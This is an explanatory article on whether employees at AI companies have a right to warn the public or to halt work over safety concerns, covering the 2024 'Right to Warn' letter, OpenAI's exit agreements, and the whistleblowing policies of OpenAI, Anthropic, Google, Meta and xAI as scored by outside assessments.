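# Employees' rights to warn the public and to halt work at AI companies

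## The 2024 letter and the power it did not ask for

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their employees learn things about those systems that outsiders cannot see, such as what a model can do, how it behaved in testing, and which tests the company rushed or left out. Since 2024 some of these employees, together with lawyers, campaigners and a few legislators, have pressed for what people in the field call a right to warn, which would let employees tell outsiders about dangers without losing their jobs or their savings. A halt right is a different power that would let an employee who sees a danger make the work stop until somebody has reviewed it. A company can grant either right without the other, so an employee with only the right to warn could not stop the work.

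The founding document of the right to warn is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, published on 4 June 2024. They asked the companies to accept four principles about criticism, reporting and disclosure. They did not ask for the power to stop a training run (the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities) or to hold back a release, and the words "pause", "halt" and "stop" do not appear in the letter.

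### Four things an employee can do

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between a right to warn and a power to halt work. An engineer at an AI company learns at six in the evening that a colleague skipped a safety test on a new model. The test checks whether the model tries to get around limits on its access. The company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, does not allow any use of the model before this test. Internal deployment, meaning use inside the company before or without a public release, begins at midnight. Several hundred staff will then have the model write and run code on the company's servers.

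She can report the concern internally to her manager, the safety team or the company hotline. This informs the people who decide, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. If a manager with authority over the launch reads her message at eight and takes it seriously, the launch will be delayed. But if the manager is on a plane, or thinks the test can wait until Thursday, the model will be running by morning.

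Refusal means declining to take part in the work personally. If an employee refuses to switch on a model, a colleague can do it instead. Her refusal has more force when she is hard to replace, say because only she holds the right credentials, but even then it delays the work only until the company finds someone else who can log in.

If her company recognises a halt right, she can make the midnight deployment wait for a review. By morning the model is still off, and either the test is under way or someone with more authority has issued an override, a decision to continue despite the halt. Most workable versions of the right would need some kind of override, because she may be wrong; a colleague may have run the test on Tuesday and forgotten to log it, for example. The halt keeps the model off while people argue about whether to run it, whereas without a halt right the model would run until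 someone won the argument for stopping it.

Finally, she can make an external disclosure, which means telling a regulator, an independent body, the press or the public about the risk. This is a public warning only if she tells everyone, since a confidential letter to a government office informs only that office. Either way, a disclosure sent at seven in the evening is unlikely to stop a launch at midnight, unless her managers hear of it and fear it enough to act first. By the time the model is running the next morning, a reporter may have phoned the company for comment, and a regulator may open the message at nine. The later effects could be large, since managers who expect headlines may switch the model off by Friday and take more care with the next one.

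Each of these acts can bring retaliation, which is adverse treatment of an employee because she reported, refused, halted or disclosed. Protection against retaliation makes it safer for her to act, but it does not change the act's effect on the launch. This matters for understanding the 2024 letter, because its signatories mostly wanted such protection.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

They wanted it because of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story at Vox, reported that the ban lasted for life and that a former employee who even acknowledged the agreement would breach it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the passage. People who would not sign stood to lose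 their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's summary of documents that Vox later obtained.

Accounts differ on how long this had gone on. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that finds confidential advice and legal help for AI insiders, traces the practice to 2017. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI that year, remembers an agreement without the financial threat. The company was still only a nonprofit, he held no equity, and he believes the threat applied to people employed after 2019. His comment is one of many first-hand statements in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #8* (2024), published in the weeks after the letter. Outsiders did not hear about the terms for years because the people who signed had also promised not to mention them.

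Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and did not sign the exit paperwork. He had worked there for two years on the governance and safety teams, focusing on forecasting. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety" and spend more time and money guarding against the risks of AI. Altman seemed to agree, but in Kokotajlo's view nothing much changed, even though his concerns had gone as high as an internal report can go. The paperwork gave him 60 days to sign or lose his equity, and he and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company later was worth more. AIWI estimates that the equity made up about 85% of the family's net worth, and press estimates valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. When he first mentioned the decision publicly, in an online comment on 11 May, he added that he wasn't yet sure what he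 wanted to say with that freedom.

The company backed down within days. Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, and by her account OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On 18 May Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents with such provisions. A company memo told former staff that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

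The company's emails differed in how fully they released people. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted a message in which the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which, as Mowshowitz pointed out, is weaker than revoking it. Schlatter's email released him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning that the agreement existed, so he wrote to the personnel department for permission to say that he had been released. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR after leaving OpenAI, noted that her agreement could be changed only by a document signed by both sides, but the release came in an informal email. By AIWI's count, only five people have said publicly that the company released them, out of perhaps more than 500 who signed.

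A second limit shaped the letter more. Kokotajlo had accepted confidentiality duties when he joined OpenAI, and they still applied after he left. The company's retreat in May 2024 left him free to call it reckless, but he could not say much about what he had seen there that made him think so. Gazetteer SF reported that on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that June, he called it "tricky" to give details.

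By then Kokotajlo had a lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Lessig had read the Vox story and offered to represent him for free. Kokotajlo passed his name to colleagues, and within about a week of the letter Lessig was representing fifteen former OpenAI employees. He told Gazetteer SF that California treats vested options as wages, so a company cannot withhold them to make someone promise silence. If he was right, the threat to withhold them had little legal force, but hundreds of people had signed anyway.

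In July 2024 it came out that Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The same month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. Five senators wrote to Altman asking for assurances. The Commission has not announced any action on the complaint.

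### Who signed

Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them gave their names (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler), and all five had left the company. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The remaining two signatories were Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda was the only signatory who criticised the industry under his own name while working in it. Three well-known computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter without signing it.

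SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) and The Spokesman-Review wrongly listed Anthropic among the signatories' employers. The only basis for this is the line after Nanda's name, "formerly Anthropic", which records an earlier job. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) and VentureBeat counted the companies correctly. The error matters because a letter from staff at three leading companies would be better evidence of a common complaint than this one was. This letter best documents unhappiness at OpenAI. Nanda wrote that he had no particular warning to give about either of his employers, and had signed partly to show that the demand was not aimed at OpenAI alone.

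### The four principles

The signatories argue that AI companies know a great deal that nobody else does about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak duties to share this information with governments, and no duty to share it with anyone else. Employees could disclose it, but their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that may be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, since it mostly covers illegal conduct and many of the risks in question were legal to create. Legislators have since taken up this last point. The letter's four principles follow fairly naturally from the signatories' reasoning, and each addresses an obstacle that keeps what employees know from people who might use it.

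Under the letter's first principle, a company would neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested economic benefits. This would ban the kind of agreement at issue in the exit-agreement affair. The principle specifies no recipient, so the criticism may go to anybody. It leaves confidentiality agreements alone, though. Barnes, in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, thought those did more than the non-disparagement clauses to keep people quiet, because nearly any criticism based on something a researcher saw at work would breach them. The wording on retaliation is also narrow. A company could fire a critic or pass her over for promotion without breaking the promise, as long as it left her vested equity untouched.

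The second principle asks a company to create a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to the board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check for themselves that nobody can trace them, whereas with an ordinary hotline they have to trust the operator. Leopold Aschenbrenner's story shows why they might want that. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control future systems more capable than people, and he says that he sent the board a memo on the company's weak security after a serious incident. The personnel department gave him a formal warning for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for a leak, but he says someone told him that the memo was why the company fired him instead of warning him again. This is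 only his side, though Mowshowitz, writing more than a week after Aschenbrenner told the story, had seen no denial from the company.

Under the third principle, a company would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise risk-related concerns with the same three recipients and with the public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected. Much depends on this condition, and the signatories did not say how far it extends. A model's architecture is plainly a trade secret, but they left open whether the fact that a company skipped a test is one too, and a company lawyer would have good reason to argue that it is.

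Only the fourth principle covers making confidential information public. Under it, a company would not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once there is an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until then, employees would keep the freedom to go to the public.

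The bargain is meant to give companies an incentive to build the channel that the second principle describes. A company that builds it can mostly keep its secrets, while one that doesn't risks having them published in a newspaper. Mowshowitz reports that Saunders and Ziegler both explained the letter this way, saying that the aim was to get a working procedure built and used, and that companies would have little reason to build one if neglecting it had no consequences.

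The fourth principle was the part that people inside the industry objected to. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought it was so broad and poorly defined that it gave safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, and that a right to discuss risk without confidential material would have been enough. He is wrong about companies with an adequate process, because under the letter their employees must use that process first. He is closer to right about companies without one, where the only restraint on an employee who decides to publish is the signatories' acceptance that disclosures should avoid unnecessary detail, and the employee judges what is necessary. In June 2024 no AI company was known to offer an anonymous process reaching all three recipients. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signatories, accepted the first three principles but also thought the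 fourth went too far. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and would have settled for letting companies fire someone for disclosing secrets, as long as they did not sue or blacklist them for sounding an alarm.

### What the principles would do for someone trying to stop work

Suppose the engineer is back at her desk at six in the evening, and her company has accepted all four principles and intends to honour them.

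Suppose an employee sees a risk in a model that her company will deploy at midnight. The first principle of the 2024 letter lets her write on social media that her employer cuts corners, without fear for her equity. The third lets her name the risk to a regulator or a journalist, if she can do so without giving away a trade secret. Neither principle gives her any authority over the model or obliges anyone who has that authority to wait for a response to her warning.

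The second principle would put her concern in front of the board, which can stop a launch, but it guarantees only that the message arrives. Directors meet a few times a year and are unlikely to be checking the hotline at seven in the evening, and the independent organisation would have no power over the company's servers. The principle sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the work to wait for one.

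Anonymity, which is central to the second principle, suits reporting better than halting. The recipient of a report can often check the information without knowing who sent it, for example by finding out whether the test results exist. A halt is an exercise of power, so someone has to confirm that the person calling it holds that power and is not a prankster or a rival. The reviewer will also want to ask her at once what she saw and how she knows, since every hour of delay hurts the company. And if only six people knew of the skipped test, a halt that cites it reveals that the caller is one of those six. A trusted intermediary might get round these problems by confirming that the caller is an employee and relaying questions and answers. The letter includes no such arrangement and did not need one, because its signatories were designing a channel for concerns.

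Under the fourth principle, if her company has built an adequate process for raising concerns, she must use it before she may publish anything confidential. She can go public without that step only if the company has failed to build one. So the better her company behaves, the longer she must wait before she can tell the public which test her colleague skipped, and the model will be running all that time. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it doesn't help an employee who needs an answer by midnight.

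The signatories never defined when "other processes have failed", so an employee cannot tell how long she must wait before going public. A process might have failed when nobody replies, though the letter sets no deadline for a reply. It might also have failed when the board replies that it has considered the matter and will carry on. On that reading every override is a failure, and any employee who loses an argument may publish the evidence. On a stricter reading, a process fails only if it never gave the concern a fair hearing, so an override with written reasons would end the matter, however dangerous she still thought the work. The signatories also did not say who decides which reading applies, whether the employee, the company, the independent organisation or a court some years later. The choice matters even more if a company grants a halt right, because an engineer who is overridden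 would need to know whether she is free to speak or must keep quiet.

Hilton, one of the signatories, came close to describing the missing power. In a statement accompanying the letter, he praised OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as well drafted, but pointed out that the teams who carry it out work under commercial pressure and may have "little recourse" if they don't get enough time to finish. A team in that position needs the launch delayed. Hilton instead proposed an assurance that employees could responsibly disclose their concerns without retaliation, which would let the team tell somebody afterwards that it had run out of time.

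In his only concrete complaint to the press, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this when the story came out. Whether or not the allegation was true, the public learned of it after the release, and a right to warn would at best have let them learn of it sooner.

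The letter gives no reason for leaving out a power to halt, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that eight of the thirteen signatories had already left their companies. Former employees can warn the public but have no work to stop, so a halt right would have done nothing for most of the group. Another likely reason is the signatories' view of corporate governance. They wrote that they did not believe special internal structures were enough to keep these companies in check, and a halt right is an internal structure. It works only if the company respects the halt, and people who had watched OpenAI's leadership through the exit-agreement affair would understandably put more faith in outsiders. Half a year earlier, OpenAI's board had also fired Altman, only for him to return within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. If the board could not enforce its own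 decision, a halt called by a single engineer must have seemed unlikely to hold.

### OpenAI's reply and the fire alarm

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied the same day that the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company said employees could take concerns to an anonymous integrity hotline or to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and safety leaders. Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) has the fullest version of the reply. OpenAI told the website that it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements, a broader claim than the memo, which made an exception for mutual agreements. It also objected to disclosures of confidential information, which it said could help "bad actors" and damage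 the United States' lead in AI. Google, whose DeepMind staff had also signed the letter, declined to comment.

OpenAI's reply falls short of the letter's own terms. The hotline, which dated from April 2024, took anonymous messages, but according to OpenAI's later description, the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle them, and some may go on to the board's audit committee. Because the messages do not go to regulators or an independent organisation, the hotline would not count as the adequate process described in the fourth principle. On the signatories' reasoning, OpenAI's employees would therefore have kept their freedom to go public. (OpenAI has since published a fuller policy on raising concerns.) Ziegler made a simpler objection, telling CNN that outsiders have great difficulty judging how seriously the company takes its commitments on safety testing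 (*OpenAI insiders' open letter warns of 'serious risks'*, 2024).

Neither the hotline nor the committee gave an employee a way to stop anything. The committee was a week old, and Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024) described its job as advising the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Altman was a member, alongside three other directors and five engineering executives. If the engineer had worked at OpenAI in June 2024 and reported the skipped test to this committee, she would have been asking a body that included the chief executive to advise the board to delay his launch. It might have done so, but she would have had no right to insist on it, and nothing obliged OpenAI to wait for the committee's advice.

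Other critics complained that the letter said too little. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), found few specifics and noted that the people who sign such letters rarely explain what safe development would look like in practice. A commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, found it baffling that people who feared for humanity had written about their contracts. The signatories' answer, which Newton acknowledged, was that their contracts prevented them from being specific. But this does not answer his complaint about practice, because they could have written, without disclosing anything confidential, that a company should not deploy a model while an employee's safety objection is awaiting review.

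According to AIWI, Lessig likened protections for a right to warn to having fire alarms in schools. The comparison works well for the person raising the alarm. Any teacher or pupil who smells smoke may set it off without asking the head, and nobody should punish them for an honest mistake. They can also do so anonymously, as the signatories wanted for their reporting channel. But a school alarm also stops the lesson and sends everyone outside before anybody knows whether there is a fire, and they stay there until someone has checked. That is much closer to a halt right than to anything in the four principles, under which employees could raise a warning, perhaps publicly, while the work continued.

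Schools can do this because a false alarm takes up only twenty minutes. In the engineer's case, it would take up a night. A false alarm during a training run that occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks would cost far more, and a company asked to grant a right to halt work would want to know who may call a halt, for which kinds of work, and how quickly a reviewer must arrive.

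## What company policies now allow

No major AI company has published a rule that lets an ordinary employee stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Several have written policies on how employees can raise concerns and how they are protected if they do. OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026, and does not appear to have changed it since. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and revised it in February 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published only fragments by June 2026, the date of the latest systematic check.

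The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic texts with the four principles of the 2024 letter. The last two rows cover refusal and halting, which the signatories did not ask for.

| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025, revised February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism over risk (first principle) | Not covered | Not covered, but OpenAI says it uses non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements | Not the subject of this policy, but the RSP contains a pledge against clauses that discourage safety concerns |
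| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body (second principle) | Anonymous hotline to company staff, who pass some misconduct cases to a board committee | Anonymous hotline to company staff, who may pass safety concerns to a board committee | Anonymous channel to a senior executive, for RSP breaches only |
| Freedom to raise risks with outsiders, trade secrets aside (third principle) | Government agencies | Any outside authority, with no notice to OpenAI | Government, for possible violations of law |
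| Protection for publishing confidential information after other processes fail (fourth principle) | None | None, apart from narrow exceptions in the EU | None, but the company itself may tell the public about serious cases |
| Protection for refusal | Not covered | Refusal to take part in misconduct | Refusal to take part in a suspected RSP violation |
| Power to halt work | None | None | None |

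OpenAI and Anthropic have moved furthest on the first principle, which concerns the kind of contract that started the dispute. Both answered questions about their contracts for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies. OpenAI said it has no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones, though its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures. Anthropic has pledged in the RSP not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from raising safety concerns. It has also promised that no such clause will stop anyone from disclosing that the clause exists, which addresses the secrecy that hid OpenAI's old terms for years.

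Meta, by contrast, has enforced a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, signed when she left. Under an emergency arbitration ruling that Meta obtained, she may not promote her memoir or disparage the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000. A memoir is not a safety warning, but a Meta researcher who signs a similar agreement on leaving might face similar penalties for breaking it.

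Neither company has built the whole process that the second principle describes. OpenAI tells its staff that it cannot see the metadata of anonymous reports and can exchange messages with a reporter without learning their identity. This is useful but falls short of the verifiable anonymity the signatories asked for. The reports also still go only to the company's own staff.

### A skipped test at OpenAI

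OpenAI's January 2026 policy handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. It defines misconduct as conduct that breaks the law or company policy, or that endangers health and safety in the workplace. Examples include intentional violations of policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. If an engineer reports that a colleague skipped a required safety test, her report could fit either definition. It would be a report of misconduct if he skipped the test on purpose, and probably a safety concern if he forgot.

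When OpenAI receives a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, which gathers documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

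OpenAI wants employees to raise safety concerns first through normal business channels, such as launch discussions, because it says these questions take a lot of context to judge. Employees can also escalate a concern at any time to the Compliance team, directly or through its hotline. Compliance and subject-matter experts then check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision already in the proper hands, or they may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that reviews test results and advises on safeguards) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

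A review of this kind could help the engineer a good deal if the people launching the model do not know that the test is missing, because telling them may be enough. It helps much less if they know and have decided to go ahead. The reviewers could then close the matter without asking whether the model is safe to run, because the right people made the decision with sufficient information. The reviewers could still escalate it, but OpenAI does not say when they must.

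OpenAI also may not respond to her before the midnight launch. The two-day and 30-day promises appear in the part of its policy on misconduct. For safety concerns, the company promises only to tell her when the review has ended. Its survey answers to the institute didn't make this distinction, so it may apply the deadlines to both. Even if it does, an acknowledgement within two business days could reach her well after the launch.

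In October 2024 OpenAI sent concerns about business or policy choices, including launches, to whichever teams were responsible for the subject, so an engineer's complaint about a launch could have gone to the people launching the model. The route to a board committee is an improvement. But the old policy was arguably better on safety testing. Its list of misconduct to report included any violation of company policy on the safe testing of AI, while the 2026 list specifies intentional violations. A careless breach that would once have led to an investigation may now get only the lighter review.

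OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, the company says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is reasonable advice for most workplace disagreements, since a company that halted work over each one would get little done. It is less reassuring for someone who thinks a model is dangerous, because well-meaning people can debate a launch thoroughly and still get it wrong.

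An employee's complaint also has to concern something the company treats as a requirement. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests of its latest model only after broad internal deployment. An engineer who objected that outsiders had not yet examined the model would have been objecting to normal practice.

She might also have trouble finding the right colleague. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The team had monitored catastrophic risks and, for GPT-5, compiled the report on safeguards that went to the Safety Advisory Group. The new arrangement may work just as well, but she would need to know which group is now responsible for the test.

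### The same test at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

At Anthropic she would use a policy that covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. This clearly includes skipping a test that the RSP requires, whether or not her colleague meant to skip it. Anthropic has not published its internal policy on other wrongdoing, so AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) stresses that the published text is incomplete.

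The engineer can report anonymously through a system from NAVEX, an outside supplier. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan held that post in December 2025. If the report concerns the officer's own behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president. In the February 2026 revision, the company expanded the reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route suits the engineer because her colleague may have run the test and forgotten to log it.

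Anthropic appears to set no deadlines for responding to employees' reports. The Future of Life Institute gave it zero out of ten both for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives these reports, also approves the company's Risk Reports together with the chief executive, under version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from April 2026. In the Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and decides whether to proceed. An officer who agrees with an employee's warning is therefore well placed to delay a launch, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team would have to find someone who could. If the officer already knew about the problem, the employee would be complaining to one of the people responsible for it, so the RSP promises at least one other recipient, an executive who does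 not report to the officer.

Anthropic lists two further channels in its Transparency Hub, which it updated in July 2026. One is a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The other is an emergency alerting and response system, which Anthropic says is for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. A missing test on an internal model is a different sort of problem. Anthropic also doesn't say that an alert pauses any work.

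After the two Anthropic executives approve a Risk Report, they share their decision, the report and internal feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. An employee's objection could reach the directors this way if it is included in the internal feedback. But Anthropic publishes a Risk Report only every three to six months, so this is a poor way to raise an objection to a launch at midnight.

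Google has not published a policy for DeepMind's staff beyond its general code of conduct, which names reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey in late 2025, it said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90, and that people may escalate internally and to regulators if it misses these deadlines. These were the firmest deadlines any company reported in the survey, but nobody outside Google can read the policy to check them, and in 2026 the company told the institute only that nothing had changed.

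Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff and publishes a summary in its code of conduct. In mid-2026 it was still developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers to the public. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This has the same advantage and drawback as Anthropic's arrangement, since the Chief AI Officer can presumably stop a launch but may also want it to happen.

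xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has published the least of the American companies. In late 2025 it told the institute that employees could report to their manager, the legal department, the personnel department or a public authority, and that it set no deadlines. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that publish annual statistics on internal reports. Microsoft is not among the nine companies the institute grades, and none of those nine was publishing comparable figures in mid-2026, so outsiders cannot tell how many safety concerns their employees raise or what becomes of them. Anthropic has come closest. It gave the evaluation group METR some information about how its reporting system is used, and promised to monitor the system and have it reviewed internally and externally.

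### Telling people outside the company

OpenAI now tells employees that they are always free to report to outside authorities, including regulators, law enforcement and Congress, without notifying the company first. It also says that it protects them from retaliation if they act in good faith. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI said only that it did not prohibit such reports. The company now also refers staff to the California attorney general's hotline, including for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues.

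OpenAI lists the unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as an example of misconduct, in the same policy that asks employees to report misconduct by their colleagues. An engineer who told a journalist the details of the missing test could therefore be investigated, while a colleague who had merely forgotten the test might face only the informal review. When OpenAI (2026) announced the revision, it defended distinguishing between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets by citing the importance of its technology to US national security. The ban on revealing secrets also covers former employees, but not disclosures that the law protects. OpenAI does not say whether the fact that a test was skipped counts as a secret, a question the letter's third principle also left open.

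The position is somewhat different in the EU, where OpenAI must follow EU whistleblowing rules. OpenAI explains in an appendix that the law may protect a public disclosure in limited circumstances. An employee may be protected if she has already reported the concern internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. She may also be protected if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or allow someone to hide the evidence.

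These conditions are quite close to the letter's fourth principle, and they improve on it by using a deadline to determine when other processes have failed. An engineer in Dublin may therefore have some protection for a public warning that a colleague in San Francisco does not get from the company's policy. The Dublin engineer would still have to show that her case fits, because the appendix concerns breaches of EU law and a missing internal test might not be one.

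Anthropic protects employees who report possible violations of law to the government. It also says in its RSP noncompliance policy that the company itself may notify the public of serious cases it has substantiated. Such a notice could be valuable because it would carry more weight than an anonymous leak. But the company would decide whether to issue one, and would do so only after its own investigation had confirmed the violation. An employee who disagrees with the finding gets no permission to publish anything.

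The companies' survey answers look more generous than their policies. In late 2025 the institute asked whether they explicitly protect employees who disclose to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the most favourable answer, "broadly protected". OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, which is a much narrower promise. xAI chose a more limited answer, that it protected reports to a competent regulator, which may simply have been more candid. The institute seems to have partly noticed the problem. In its 2026 scores for the protection of public disclosure, it gave Anthropic zero out of ten, OpenAI five and Google ten, although Google's score is based on a policy the public cannot read.

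### What the outside assessments measure

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed review of any of these texts, although AIWI calls it preliminary. AIWI had worked with a group of whistleblowing scholars and lawyers to assess OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. The 2026 revision met eight of them fully or partly, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. The three were a stronger role for the Compliance team in place of the legal department, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for communicating with people who report concerns. AIWI does not take credit for the changes, because OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

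AIWI counts the separate category as an improvement because the old policy left employees unsure what they could report, and the new list of examples is indeed much clearer. But the category also gave OpenAI a place to put safety concerns that it does not formally investigate, a drawback that AIWI's assessment does not discuss at length.

According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy still has several gaps. Employees who disagree with the outcome cannot appeal it, and they have no direct path to the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not say how independent Compliance is from the legal and personnel departments or from executives. The policy also does not include a commitment to the monthly updates that California law requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

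The most serious gap is that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that a policy does not normally change this unless the company says so. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's 2024 policy, asking how much of it was public relations. The 2026 definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager who wanted to punish the engineer might present the punishment as a poor review.

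AIWI advises people with serious concerns to see a lawyer before they use an internal channel. It cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures in which three quarters of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their companies, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If these two groups were comparable, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. The ratio is only a rough indication, because one group is people who won awards and the other is people who were punished. The figures also come from companies of all kinds, mostly in cases about financial wrongdoing.

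The Future of Life Institute covers more companies in less depth. It rates each policy from zero to ten on 29 features, which it took from international standards and supplemented with AI-specific items. It counts survey answers as well as published texts, and gives zero where it has no information. In July 2026 Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Mistral and Alibaba were the only European or Chinese developers to score above zero, with 0.5 each.

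The small differences between the top scores mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which the company promises in its January policy. It gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, though AIWI could find no such channel in the same policy. Google got zero for acknowledging reports within a week, although it had told the institute that it does so. The scores are more convincing where they show a large gap between xAI and the four companies above it, and where nearly every company gets zero, such as for publishing figures on how well its reporting system works.

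A good policy score also does not guarantee that a company will treat its employees well. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company undermined them by enforcing its non-disparagement agreement against Wynn-Williams. It also recorded that OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, and the public record does not establish whether her opposition played any part.

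Employees may not know what their company's policy contains. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders for *AI Companies*, its campaign to get the companies to publish their policies, and found that a large share did not know or understand the internal system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. The interviewees had agreed to talk to an organisation that helps whistleblowers, so they may be warier than most of their colleagues.

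None of the institute's 29 features covers halting work or refusing to do it. An AI company could score ten on every one, handle an engineer's report about a launch properly, and still go ahead with the launch.

### Who can refuse and who can stop the work

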